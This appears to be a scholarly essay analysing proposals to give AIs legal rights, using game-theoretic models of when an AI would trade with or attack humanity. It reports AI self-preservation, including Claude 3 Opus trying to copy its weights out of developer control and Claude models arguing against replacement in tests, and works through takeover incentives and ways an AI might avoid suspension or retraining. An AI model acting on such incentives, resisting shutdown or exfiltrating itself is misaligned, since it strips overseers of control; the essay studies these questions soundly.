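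Hoel and Aguirre think this could begin without any legislature deciding that AIs are persons. They report that Delaware is exploring a new kind of company, similar to a single-member limited liability company, that an AI agent would run by itself. Companies have gained many of the rights of persons over the past few centuries, and in the United States they can spend money to influence elections. An AI in charge of a company could use all these rights. Hoel warns that this could start in 2027.

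*Human Indignity* (2018) describes an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that anyone can already give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The algorithm could then form more companies and put other algorithms in control of them.

This is a problem for Salib and Goldstein too. They would deny AIs a right to reproduce, and they suggest forbidding AIs to gain power by investing in weapons or political influence. An AI that could get a company's rights without these restrictions would have little reason to accept a more limited set. It is less certain that contract rights would lead to full personhood, since foreign companies and non-citizens have kept theirs without gaining the vote. But neither group can multiply at will, and the history of companies shows that legal persons can gain rights nobody originally planned to give them.

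The comparison with companies has another weakness. As *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out, people make a company's decisions, and courts can trace those decisions to them. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing.

In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) also want people to remain answerable for the machines they build. One of their examples is Character.AI, which was sued over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had talked to its chatbot for months. It argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law did not apply because the company provided a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument.

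Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AIs would own property, so some could pay damages. Regulators could also require them to log their use of computing power and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Hoel and Aguirre similarly want AIs to be registered and to make decisions that humans can read in court. But they also want a human in control of every AI, whereas Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be free to pursue their own goals. *From Slaves to Synths?* adds that AIs can take part in commerce without becoming legal persons. That is true of an AI that trades on its owner's behalf, but such an AI keeps nothing for itself and so has nothing to lose by attacking.

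### Refusing to build, or keeping the switch

According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark all fear that rights would outlaw the off-switch humans need if an AI becomes dangerous. In December 2025 Bengio told the *Guardian* that AI was showing signs of self-preservation and that humans should be ready to pull the plug. Salib and Goldstein cite similar behaviour as a reason to offer AIs a bargain. Which response is better depends largely on whether humans will still be able to shut an AI down when they need to.

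Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid the problem by not building dangerous agents, which they describe as systems that combine intelligence, ways to change the world and lasting goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" with as much intelligence as possible and as little as possible of the other two. A system with no lasting goals would have no reason to resist shutdown and no use for wages, so there would be nothing to bargain over. But companies want AIs that act for them over long periods, and one developer's restraint does not stop another from building them.

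Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, calls for "a strict immigration policy for machine minds". He borrows the bioethicist Nicholas Agar's argument against radically enhanced humans, which holds that people have no duty to create beings that would replace or govern them, and that even a well-meaning power would threaten their autonomy if they could not understand it. This objection would hold even if Salib and Goldstein were right that contract rights would promote peace, because AIs could honour every contract and still end up running human affairs.

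Salib and Goldstein ask what the law should do once AGIs exist, so their argument is not a reason to build them. A government could try to ban such systems and still prepare for the ban to fail. Alexander and Simon, for example, call their own proposal a possible plan B to a ban.

### When rights could increase the danger

Salib and Goldstein answer the fear that rights would strengthen AIs using their three classes of power. Rights would make little difference with low-power AIs, which humans could control anyway, and none with high-power AIs, because humans would be "dead either way". Rights matter for moderate-power AIs. In the model, those AIs attack if they have no rights, so conflict is "practically assured". Granting them rights may prevent the conflict, and at worst delays it.

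A delay can still be costly. A moderate-power AI might use its rights to become a high-power one and then attack. Humans would have had some chance against the original AI, and if they had won, they might have decided not to build another. Salib and Goldstein therefore concede that rights would increase risk if three conditions held together:

- The AI has moderate power when it receives the rights.
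- It can use the rights to become meaningfully more powerful.
- It becomes so powerful that attacking humans would cost it little and trading with them would bring it nothing.

They think rights are much more likely to reduce risk than to increase it. But the last condition is stricter than it needs to be, since an AI can gain by attacking even if war is still risky and trade is still profitable.

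This conclusion also depends heavily on how likely conflict would be without rights. Suppose humans would lose half of early conflicts with moderately powerful AIs. Rights would prevent those conflicts but leave a 25% chance that an AI later became overwhelmingly strong and destroyed humanity.

| Chance of early conflict without rights | Risk of human defeat without rights | Risk with rights |
|---|---|---|
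| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 10% | 25% |

Granting rights halves the chance of defeat if conflict is certain without them, but makes defeat two and a half times as likely if the chance of conflict without them is only 20%.

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) gives independent reasons to expect conflict. Threatening to destroy an AI unless it adopts human values can work only if the AI acts to preserve itself and humans keep a permanent advantage over it in knowledge and physical power. Sekatskaya thinks that current models already act to preserve themselves, but that humans can't keep that advantage over faster and more intelligent systems. AIs would then have reason to hide their goals and eventually take over.

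Part of the evidence is an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting where the model had a chance to copy its weights out of its developer's control, it tried 35–80% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time when it had no information about the new goals its developer was training it to follow. This suggests that what an AI expects humans to do to it can strongly affect its behaviour, which supports trying to change those expectations. But behaviour that varies so much with the circumstances does not show that conflict is practically assured. Sekatskaya's claim that humans will lose their advantage also supports the sceptics, because humans who can no longer threaten a stronger AI may not be able to hold it to a bargain.

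### Rights with a reversible off-switch

Alexander and Simon argue that Bengio and others are wrong to think that rights would outlaw an off-switch. They distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys an AI, from an off-switch, which suspends it but preserves its weights and current state so that humans can restart it later. Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

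Alexander and Simon see no legal obstacle to dissolving an AI that has only the kind of personhood a company has, since governments can dissolve companies. That may reassure humans, but an AI that the government could dissolve at will would have less reason to expect a long and profitable peace.

The case is harder if the law recognises the AI as a natural person. Alexander and Simon assume that such an AI would have a fundamental right to continued existence, comparable to a human's right to life. Suspension would restrict the AI's liberty, as quarantine restricts a patient's, without violating that right. Courts already allow such restrictions to protect the public if officials follow a fair procedure.

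Under their scheme, a trusted AI without personhood, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, would monitor the others and immediately suspend any that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AIs would then review the case, with an agent representing the suspended AI. If the suspension continued, the board would review it regularly, and the government might have to show that no new technique could make the AI safe. Without these reviews, a suspension could become permanent, which would amount to deletion.

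Legal procedure need not delay the response to an emergency, because the AI would be suspended before the hearing. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protections would hinder testing, confinement and forced modification as well as shutdown. A reversible switch addresses only shutdown, and it would have to work on every copy of the AI.

A more serious gap is that the scheme would probably exclude the AIs that worry Salib and Goldstein most, those that nobody could align. Alexander and Simon think an AI should qualify as a natural person only if it reliably follows moral principles and can keep promises. The law would let humans switch off an AI that didn't qualify, with no guarantee of it being switched back on, so it would have the same reason to resist as before.

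### Whether every shutdown is an attack

A truly temporary suspension is not an attack in Salib and Goldstein's sense, because it doesn't stop the AI permanently. Their model has no separate move for it, and adding one changes the AI's choice.

In the state of nature, an AI that fights back against attacking humans gets 1000, and one that doesn't gets 0. Suppose humans offer to suspend the AI. If they later restart it, it returns to a peace worth 3000. If they never do, it gets 0. Accepting suspension is better than fighting if the AI thinks the chance that it will be restarted is above one in three. If it could also trade after its return, peace would be worth more than 5000, and a chance of one in five would be enough. Contract rights could therefore make an off-switch easier for an AI to accept. But an AI strong enough to get nearly 5000 by fighting would accept suspension only if it were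 almost certain to return.

Alexander and Simon write that a suspended AI gives up no future opportunities. That may be true of an AI that only wants to go on existing, but an AI with work to do could lose customers or be replaced by newer models. Their scheme also lets courts order retraining as treatment, though they expect this to be controversial. Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack. A harmless AI that humans suspected by mistake would have good reason to accept suspension, since it could expect to return unchanged, but an AI whose goals threatened humans could expect to lose those goals and would still have reason to fight.

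## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken or deadlock

An AI that expects humans to restart it after a suspension has less reason to fight than one that expects deletion, even if the two have the same goals and strength. Such differences can change which game humans and AIs are playing. Salib and Goldstein describe their payoffs for the state of nature as reasonable and note that classic models of conflict between great powers look much the same, but they offer no measurements. Changing one payoff at a time shows how much the game depends on each.

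### Changing one payoff at a time

| What changes for one side | Attacks a peaceful opponent | Mutual peace | Mutual attack | Attacked without fighting back | Its game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5000 | 3000 | 1000 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A surprise attack brings less | **2500** | 3000 | 1000 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| Being subdued is bearable | 5000 | 3000 | 1000 | **1500** | Chicken |
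| It would probably win a less destructive war | 5000 | 3000 | **3200** | 0 | Deadlock |

Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5000 only if the attacker can use everything it seizes. An AI that destroyed humanity would inherit power stations and data centres that people now run and repair. If it could keep only half of the captured resources in use, the attack would bring it 2500, which is less than the 3000 it gets from peace. A "dead hand" that destroyed half of what the AI seized would have the same effect. The AI would then be in a stag hunt, and would prefer peace as long as it expected humans to stay peaceful. But the AI may not always depend on human labour. Once it could keep more than 60% of the captured resources in use, perhaps because it had better robots, it would again gain more from attacking peaceful humans than from peace.

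In chicken, each side would rather be subdued than fight a mutual war. Humans might see a war fought with engineered diseases this way if they expected a victorious AI to leave them alive and fairly comfortable. An AI that expects to be deleted has nothing to gain by yielding, but it might yield if humans preserved AIs that yielded and later restarted them.

Chicken is not necessarily much safer than a prisoner's dilemma. Under the chicken payoffs in the table, if the opponent attacks with probability *p*, attacking has an expected payoff of 1000*p* + 5000(1 − *p*) and staying peaceful has one of 1500*p* + 3000(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 80%, so in the mixed equilibrium each side attacks 80% of the time and both attack 64% of the time. Chicken also rewards a side for recklessly making its own attack automatic, if it can prove that it has done so, because the other side then has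 no better choice than to yield.

In deadlock, a side prefers mutual war to mutual peace. Suppose a mutual war left 4000 of the original 6000 resources intact, and the AI had an 80% chance of winning it. The AI would expect 3200 from war, slightly more than the 3000 it gets from peace. Humans would expect only 800, so their payoffs would still be those of a prisoner's dilemma. War would follow unless humans offered the AI more than half of the resources. Humans facing a weak AI could also be in deadlock, since with a 90% chance of winning the same war they would expect 3600.

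Deadlock can't arise if war is as destructive as Salib and Goldstein assume. In their table, only 2000 survives a mutual attack, so even an AI that was certain to win would get less than the 3000 it gets from peace. Their claim that both sides would regret a war therefore depends on war being very destructive. When peace divides the resources equally, deadlock is possible only if more than half of them would survive a war.

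Even then, the two sides can't both be in deadlock if they judge their chances correctly, because their payoffs from war would have to add up to more than the 6000 that exists. But they could both believe they were in deadlock. If 4000 would survive a war and each side put its own chance of winning at 80%, each would expect 3200 from fighting and see no reason to avoid it.

### When the two sides face different games

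Salib and Goldstein give both sides the same payoffs, although humans and AIs differ in almost everything that determines them. If the payoffs differ, the two sides may be playing different games, and the outcome depends on how each would respond to peace and to an attack. A prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock lead to the same behaviour, because in both games attacking is a side's best response whether or not the other side attacks.

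| | Humans: dilemma or deadlock | Humans: stag hunt | Humans: chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: dilemma or deadlock** | Both attack | Both attack | AI attacks, humans yield |
| **AI: stag hunt** | Both attack | Both keep the peace, or both attack | No stable pair of fixed moves |
| **AI: chicken** | Humans attack, AI yields | No stable pair of fixed moves | One side attacks, the other yields |

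Mutual peace is stable in only one of the nine combinations, when both sides are in a stag hunt. Making the AI prefer peace is therefore not enough. If the AI would get only 2500 by attacking peaceful humans, but humans would still get 5000 by shutting down a peaceful AI, humans would attack and the AI would fight back. A dead hand, or an AI's dependence on human engineers, would not prevent this war, because neither gives humans a reason to leave the AI alone.

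Rights against deletion put humans and the AI in different games. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI is playing chicken while humans remain in a prisoner's dilemma, so humans exploit the AI and it yields. When the prize for attacking is only 3999, humans are in a stag hunt while the AI is still playing chicken, so no pair of fixed moves is stable.

### Why rival models give different answers

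Saklakov models humans as choosing between trusting an AI and shutting it down first, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. The outcome depends on the AI's "confrontation incentive", written Δ, which is what it expects to gain by seizing control instead of cooperating. If the AI receives a reward of 1 at each step, has a discount factor γ, faces a chance *s* of shutdown at each step and loses *C* in the takeover, then

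Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − *C* − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *s*))

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, Δ is 48.75 − *C*. If Δ is positive, no peace is stable. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation is one equilibrium and mutual attack is another, as in any stag hunt.

Saklakov assumes that humans never gain by attacking a peaceful AI, because they would lose its help if they shut it down. Only the AI's incentive therefore matters in Saklakov's model. Salib and Goldstein instead assume that the owner of a misaligned AI would rather give its computers to a better system. This means humans face a stag hunt in Saklakov's model and a prisoner's dilemma in Salib and Goldstein's.

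The two models also differ on what an AI gains by winning. Saklakov's AI receives the same reward at each step before and after a takeover, so it fights only to remove the risk of shutdown. Saklakov keeps that risk fixed even when humans trust the AI, but acknowledges that an AI expecting an imminent attack would have a stronger incentive to fight. If trust instead removed the risk completely, cooperating would be worth 100 and seizing control at most 99, so the AI would never attack, however little it lost in the takeover. Trust would have to be nearly complete, though, because with a 0.1% chance of shutdown at each step, the AI would still attack if it lost less than about 8 in the takeover.

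In Salib and Goldstein's model, the AI gains 2000 by attacking humans even if they pose no threat to it, because it takes the resources they would have used. Reassuring the AI that it is safe can't remove that motive. Much of the disagreement between the two models is therefore about whether an AI would attack mainly to be safe or also to take what humans have.

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, gives more weight to safety. Totschnig argues that writers on AI risk have focused on AGIs that carry out their instructions in unexpected ways and neglected the possibility that an AGI would deliberately try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, explain that Totschnig expects a period in which each side could eliminate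 the other, and thinks this could lead to war even if both were well disposed. Totschnig models this period as an assurance game, in which each side values cooperation more than dominance, and recommends that humans surrender first, provided the probability that the AGI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

The stag-hunt payoffs above show why the threshold could be moderate. Humans who foresee a mutual attack can expect 1000. If they visibly give up the ability to attack, they get 3000 from an AI that prefers peace and 0 from one that doesn't. Giving up that ability therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the AI prefers peace is above one in three. But an AI with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would attack, so the advice depends on the assumption that the AI values dominance less than cooperation.

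Mossakowski and Grass find this model too static. Each side moves only once, and humans can only attack or surrender, when they could spend years showing that they are willing to cooperate. Mossakowski and Grass would also replace the Nash equilibrium with concepts that leave more room for cooperation. In a Berge equilibrium, each player makes the move that is best for the other. Mutual peace is a Berge equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma. But to reach it, each side must know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to help, and be able to detect betrayal. Both authors accept that current AI development meets none of these conditions. An AI that tried to give humans what they wanted would also no longer have the conflicting goals that created the problem.

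Their other suggestion is a correlated equilibrium, in which both sides follow a signal from a neutral source because neither gains by ignoring it. The signal might come from a scientific model of the risks or a publicly negotiated constitution. In a stag hunt, it could be a signal for both sides to keep the peace. In chicken, it could be a signal for one side to yield, which would avoid a mutual attack. It would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player signalled to stay peaceful would still gain by attacking.

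### What contracts do to each game

Contracts help in all four games if lasting trade is worth more to each side than a successful surprise attack. They move a side from a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock into a stag hunt. The AI that expects 3200 from a mutual war prefers it to a peace worth 3000, but it would prefer trade worth 5001 to either the war or a surprise attack worth 5000.

The effect is even stronger in chicken. Each side already prefers yielding to fighting back, and would now prefer trading to attacking a peaceful opponent. Peace would be the best move whatever the other side did, so mutual attack would not be an equilibrium. Two sides already in a stag hunt would stay in one, but would have more to lose from war.

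Deadlock is arguably even harder to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, because at least one side sees nothing to gain from mutual restraint. Contracts can resolve it too if trade is valuable enough, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium in both games.

One objection is that if trade is this valuable, humans and AIs will find a way to trade whatever the law says. Realists in international relations similarly hold that states obey international law, including treaties, only when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein reply that individual judges are unlikely to enforce an AI's contract when written law treats the AI as property, even if they see that enforcing it would promote peace. AI companies are also unlikely to give obsolete systems their own bank accounts unless the law requires it.

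### Whether peace is the safer choice

Salib and Goldstein argue that two standard criteria for choosing between equilibria favour peace. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than the alternative, as peace always is in a stag hunt. When two players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant move is the one that does better on average against an opponent who is equally likely to attack or keep the peace.

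The two criteria can give different answers. In the stag hunt where a surprise attack brings 2500, both sides prefer mutual peace. But against an opponent equally likely to attack or stay peaceful, attacking brings an average of 1750 and staying peaceful only 1500. Staying peaceful is the better choice only for a side that is more than two-thirds sure the other will do the same. Showing that humans and AIs were in a stag hunt would therefore not be enough to establish that they were likely to keep the peace.

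Contracts improve the odds of peace, but how much depends on the value of trade, *V*. If the other side is equally likely to trade or attack, trading brings *V*/2 on average, while attacking brings 3000, the average of 5000 and 1000. Peace is therefore risk-dominant only if *V* is more than 6000. At 3 a round, that takes 2,001 rounds, compared with 1,667 for *V* to exceed 5000, the higher payoff from attacking.

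More generally, if *q* is the probability that the other side will trade, trading is the better choice when

*q* > 1000/(*V* − 4000)

| Rounds of trade expected | Value of trade | How sure a side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5001 | 99.9% |
| 1,750 | 5250 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 6000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

If trade were worth barely more than a successful attack, peace would hold only between sides that trusted each other almost completely. Salib and Goldstein say that the payoffs from cooperation are "far greater" than those from conflict, and peace is much the safer choice if both sides expect 5,000 rounds of trade. But their final table shows only that trade is worth more than 5000, which is not enough to show that peace is the safer choice. They accept that humans and AIs will need other ways to coordinate if the two payoffs are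 closer together.

The three-round game in their appendix does not support the claim either, because its payoffs produce a tie when the opponent is equally likely to perform the contracts or end the game. Performing yields 12 if the opponent also performs and 0 if the opponent ends the game, while ending the game yields 10 and 2 in the same two cases, so both choices average 6. Performing is better only if the opponent is more than 50% likely to perform. A fourth round of trade would raise the 12 to 16 and lower that threshold to 25%.

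A side that would lose more from an unexpected attack needs more confidence that the other side will stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that humans' greater initial resources might lower the AI's payoff when humans attack and it doesn't fight back. The game would stay the same, because this was already the AI's worst outcome. But if the payoff fell from 0 to −1000, the AI would need trade worth more than 7000, instead of 6000, to choose peace at even odds. With the payoff still at 0, the AI that expects 3200 from a mutual war would need more than 8200, or at least 2,734 rounds of trade. Contracts can resolve a deadlock, but the resulting peace needs more trade or more trust to be safe.

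### How to tell which game it is

The human payoffs in the table are probably the easiest to measure. Humans gain by attacking a peaceful AI if its replacement would be worth more to them than the help they would lose, plus the cost and risk of shutting it down. AI companies can compare the value of an old model's work with that of a new one. They already retire old models routinely, which suggests that replacement is usually worthwhile, but current models can't retaliate, and the comparison would be different for an AI that could.

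What an AI would gain from attacking depends partly on how much of the economy it could run without people. Engineers could record how long data centres, power stations and chip factories keep working without human staff, and how much of the remaining work robots can do. If an AI could use less than 60% of what it seized, even a successful attack would be worth less to it than peace. Engineers would need to repeat these measurements regularly, because better robots could turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma without any change in the AI's goals.

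Researchers could also test whether AIs attack for safety or for gain. They could give a model convincing evidence that nobody will shut it down or retrain it, and then see whether it still takes opportunities to escape or acquire resources. The result would favour the stag hunt if the model stopped and the prisoner's dilemma if it carried on. However, a model that recognised the test might behave well until it had a real opportunity. In an earlier experiment, Claude 3 Opus rarely tried to copy its weights when it had no information about its developer's new goals for it, which points towards safety as the motive. But that experiment involved only one model, and copying weights is far less serious than attacking humanity.

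To tell whether they are in a game of chicken, the two sides would need to know how the winner would treat an opponent who gives in. Humans can establish a record by restarting the AIs they suspend, but an AI has no comparable way to show how it would treat defeated humans. Whether the two sides are in deadlock depends on how destructive a war would be and who would win it, and Goldstein gives reasons to doubt that anyone could estimate this well. Each side would act on its own estimate, so humans and an AI could both attack because they believed they were in a prisoner's dilemma when they were actually in a stag hunt.

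## How much the future must count

Contracts keep the peace only if both sides value future trade more than a successful attack. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each round of trade is worth 3 to each side no matter how far in the future it is, so the total eventually passes the 5000 that an attack would bring. But people usually prefer a gain now to the same gain later, and a player who may not be around later has even more reason to. The discount factor δ measures this preference as the weight of each round's payoff relative to the previous round's.

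### When more rounds are not enough

With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). This is more than 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

| Discount factor per round | Value of endless trade | Rounds needed to pass 5000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9994 | 5000 | No number is enough |
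| 0.999 | 3000 | No number is enough |
| 0.99 | 300 | No number is enough |

Salib and Goldstein remark that discounting would in general only require more rounds. This holds in the second and third rows of the table. In the rows below, distant rounds count for so little that adding more hardly changes the total. At a discount factor of 0.999, a trade 5,000 rounds away is worth 0.02 today.

When an opponent is equally likely to trade or attack, peace is the safer choice only if trade is worth more than 6000, which requires a discount factor above 0.9995.

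### From rounds to years

How demanding a discount factor of 0.9994 is depends on how long a round lasts and why the player discounts the future. A perfectly patient player who sees a 0.06% chance in each round that trade will end has an effective discount factor of 0.9994. Trade could end because of a shutdown, a repeal of the AI's rights, or a collapse in demand for what one side sells.

| Length of a round | Gains in a year | Time to earn 5000 | Highest yearly chance of an end at which trade still pays |
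|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 1095 | 4.6 years | 20% |
| A week | 156 | 32 years | 3% |
| A month | 36 | 139 years | 0.7% |
| A year | 3 | 1,667 years | 0.06% |

(The last column assumes a perfectly patient player.)

If the two sides trade every day, peace can survive a good deal of uncertainty. If they earn 3 only once a year, almost any doubt about the future makes attack the better choice. The reason is that a year of daily trade brings 365 times as much as a single yearly trade, while the prize for attacking stays the same. This gives a rule that doesn't depend on the length of a round. Trade is worth more than attack if

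yearly gains ÷ prize > yearly discount rate + yearly chance that trade ends

With daily trade the left side is 1095/5000, or about 22%. (The table gives 20% because small daily chances compound over a year to slightly less than their sum.) An AI with a discount rate of 5% would keep trading as long as the yearly chance of trade ending was below about 17%. With weekly trade the left side is about 3%, so the same AI would attack even if it knew trade would last forever.

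Salib and Goldstein anticipate objections to their figures by calling them schematic, meant only to illustrate that many small gains are worth more than a single destructive one. The exact values of 3 and 5000 don't matter, but the illustration works only if the ratio between them is large enough. If everything an attacker could seize were worth four years of the world's output, and trade brought each side a tenth of a year's output every year, the ratio would be 2.5%. That is closer to weekly than to daily trade in the table.

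The rule also shows that greater security can help peace as much as greater wealth. Halving the right side has the same effect as doubling the gains from trade. If an AI's discount rate and the yearly chance of an end added up to less than 2%, an income of 100 a year would outweigh a prize of 5000.

### Growth, and prizes that keep paying

Gains from trade may grow, especially if AIs make the economy grow faster. Subtracting the growth rate of the gains from the right side of the rule accounts for this. In the example where the ratio is 2.5%, suppose the discount rate is 5% and the yearly chance of an end is 2%. Trade would be worth less than attack if the gains stayed constant, but more if they grew by more than 4.5% a year.

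The prize may grow too, because trade makes the other side richer and an AI's chance of winning may rise. If the prize and the gains grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at 2.5% and peace remains the better choice. If the gains grow by 5% a year and the prize by 7%, trade is worth 25% more than attack at the start, but attack becomes worth more after about 12 years. Both sides could foresee this and would then have reason to fight sooner.

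A more patient AI also puts more value on a prize that yields income every year, such as captured power stations. Suppose peace brings an AI 10 a year, with a 2% chance each year that humans end the peace. An attack has a 60% chance of bringing the AI 12 a year permanently, and otherwise leaves it with nothing.

| AI's yearly discount rate | Value of peace | Value of attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
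| 8% | 100 | 90 | Peace |
| 2% | 250 | 360 | Attack |

A more patient AI is more dangerous because victory would permanently free it from the 2% risk, and that freedom is worth more the further ahead the AI looks. Patience has the same effect in Saklakov's model, where raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the minimum chance of success at which the AI attacks from 51% to about 9%.

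If peace were completely secure, patience would make no difference in this example, because the AI would compare 10 a year with an average of 7.2. Long-term goals therefore favour peace only if the AI expects the peace to last, or if most of what it could win by attacking comes at once.

### How patient an AI would be

An AI doesn't age, and humans can store its weights indefinitely. Its goal may also have no deadline. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. That AI has no obvious reason to prefer a prime found today to one found next century. It would discount the future only because something might stop it from searching.

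Training could also produce an impatient AI. Developers often reward models for finishing tasks within minutes or hours, and an AI that cared only about its current task would put little value on years of trade. But it would also put little value on a prize that took years to win. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a prize of 5000 that arrives in five years is worth about 2000 today.

Researchers have begun to measure how language models choose between sooner and later rewards. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* describes the usual method, which is to offer a model two rewards with different delays and see which it picks. The value of a reward is its size multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay, so researchers can estimate from a series of choices how quickly the weight falls as the delay grows.

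*EconEvals* (2025) used this method to work out an implied interest rate for each model. The researchers offered $100 now or a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and varied the larger sum. If a model starts choosing to wait a year when the later payment reaches $105, its implied annual rate is about 5%. However, the researchers asked the model to choose on behalf of a user, so its choices may reflect what it considers good advice rather than any preference of its own.

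Many models have no consistent discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a small sum today and a larger one, up to about $85, after a delay. A consistent chooser waits more often when waiting earns more and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern.

A model may also simply imitate people. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model gave answers typical of a moderately impatient person. When the researchers asked how it had arrived at them, it replied that it had no preferences or use for money and had estimated a discount rate common among humans. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but this one fits the answers.

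People tend to be very impatient about short delays to an immediate reward, but more patient when choosing between two future rewards. An AI that shared this tendency would be more tempted by an immediate reward than its long-run discount rate suggests. For example, if it counted everything after the current round at 70% of its usual value, it would need a discount factor of about 0.9996 instead of 0.9994 to prefer trade.

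None of these tests involves an AI giving up something it wants. A more relevant test would let an AI agent pursue a goal over many sessions and offer it some computing power now or more later. Researchers could then vary the delay separately from the chance that the agent would still be running.

### How soon AIs are replaced

Companies currently replace their models long before trade at 3 a day would bring in 5000. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 went out of service in August 2026, 12 months after the date in its version name. Claude Opus 4 lasted 13 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Anthropic promises to keep its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, until at least November 2027, a year after its release. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 after 16 months and its reasoning model o3 after 20.

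An AI that traded every day for 13 months would earn about 1200. For trade to be worth more than attack over that period, the AI would have to earn more than 12 a day instead of 3. The service lives of these models show how often an owner finds replacement worthwhile, but not what a future AGI would expect, because these models can't trade on their own account and are too weak to attack humanity.

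Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models rather than deleting them. It has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no promise to do this for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. A model in storage earns nothing and makes no progress towards its goals. A very patient AI might treat storage as a pause if it expected to return, but not if its successors would have used up the resources it needed by then.

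Expected replacement already affects how some models behave in tests. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if the new model didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means and misbehaved only when the scenario left it no alternative.

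This suggests that the survival of an AI's goals may matter more to it than its own survival. An AI whose successor had the same goals could count the successor's future trade as part of its own, so replacement would not shorten its time horizon. But a misaligned AI can expect its owner to choose a successor with different goals. The tests also give some support to offering AIs a lawful alternative, although arguing in a fictional scenario is very different from keeping a contract for years.

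Secure rights would remove one cause of an early end, shutdown by the AI's owner. An AI that owned itself could keep running for as long as it could pay for computing power, whatever its former owner thought of it. It would still face competition from newer models, however, and might go bankrupt. Salib told Filan that a less capable AI probably has more to fear economically from its successors than humans do, because it and its successors need the same scarce resources.

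An AI close to bankruptcy would have little future trade to lose by starting a conflict. Humans could reduce this danger by guaranteeing older AIs a modest amount of computing power for as long as peace lasted. Under the rule, a small income can outweigh a large prize if it is secure enough. But humans would give something up by providing this allowance, as they would by granting rights against deletion, so they would be tempted to withdraw it once the older AIs seemed harmless.

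### A last round that both sides can see

A retirement date also gives a model's dealings a known last round, in which good behaviour can no longer earn a later reward. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI usually gives at least six months for its generally available models.

Salib and Goldstein state that their peaceful equilibrium requires a game with no fixed number of rounds, but their appendix includes a peaceful equilibrium in a game of exactly three rounds. This is possible because an attacker in that game forfeits its earlier gains, which makes the last round a stag hunt, with both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium.

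*Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) reviews research on when players can cooperate despite knowing which round is last. The usual approach needs a round with more than one equilibrium. Players can then reward good behaviour by choosing the better equilibrium at the end and punish bad behaviour by choosing the worse one. If the last round is a prisoner's dilemma, it has only one equilibrium, so players can't use it to reward or punish each other in this way.

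That happens in the appendix if attackers keep what they have earned. Suppose a lone attacker adds 10 to its earlier gains, each side adds 2 if both attack, and a side that is attacked without fighting back loses everything. Working backwards from the third round gives these totals:

| Round | Already earned | Total from trading now, given what follows | Total from attacking alone | Total if both attack |
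|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 8 | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| First | 0 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

In the third round, attacking is better than trading, and fighting back is better than losing everything, so both sides attack and finish with 10 each. A player who foresees this in the second round would rather attack at once and get 14. The same reasoning leads both sides to attack in the first round, and they finish with 2 each instead of the 12 each they would have gotten from three rounds of trade.

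This can happen even if attackers keep only part of what they have earned. A player that has already earned 8 does better by attacking in the last round than by trading if it can keep more than a quarter of that amount. The longer trade lasts, the larger the share attackers can keep without undermining peace. In the main model with no discounting, a player that could attack and keep half its earnings would still prefer to trade in the last round if the game lasted at least 3,333 rounds.

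If attackers keep everything, only future trade gives them a reason for restraint. Peace would be safe only while another 1,667 rounds lay ahead, however many had already taken place. If trade were daily and certain to end on a known date, attack would become tempting about four and a half years before that date.

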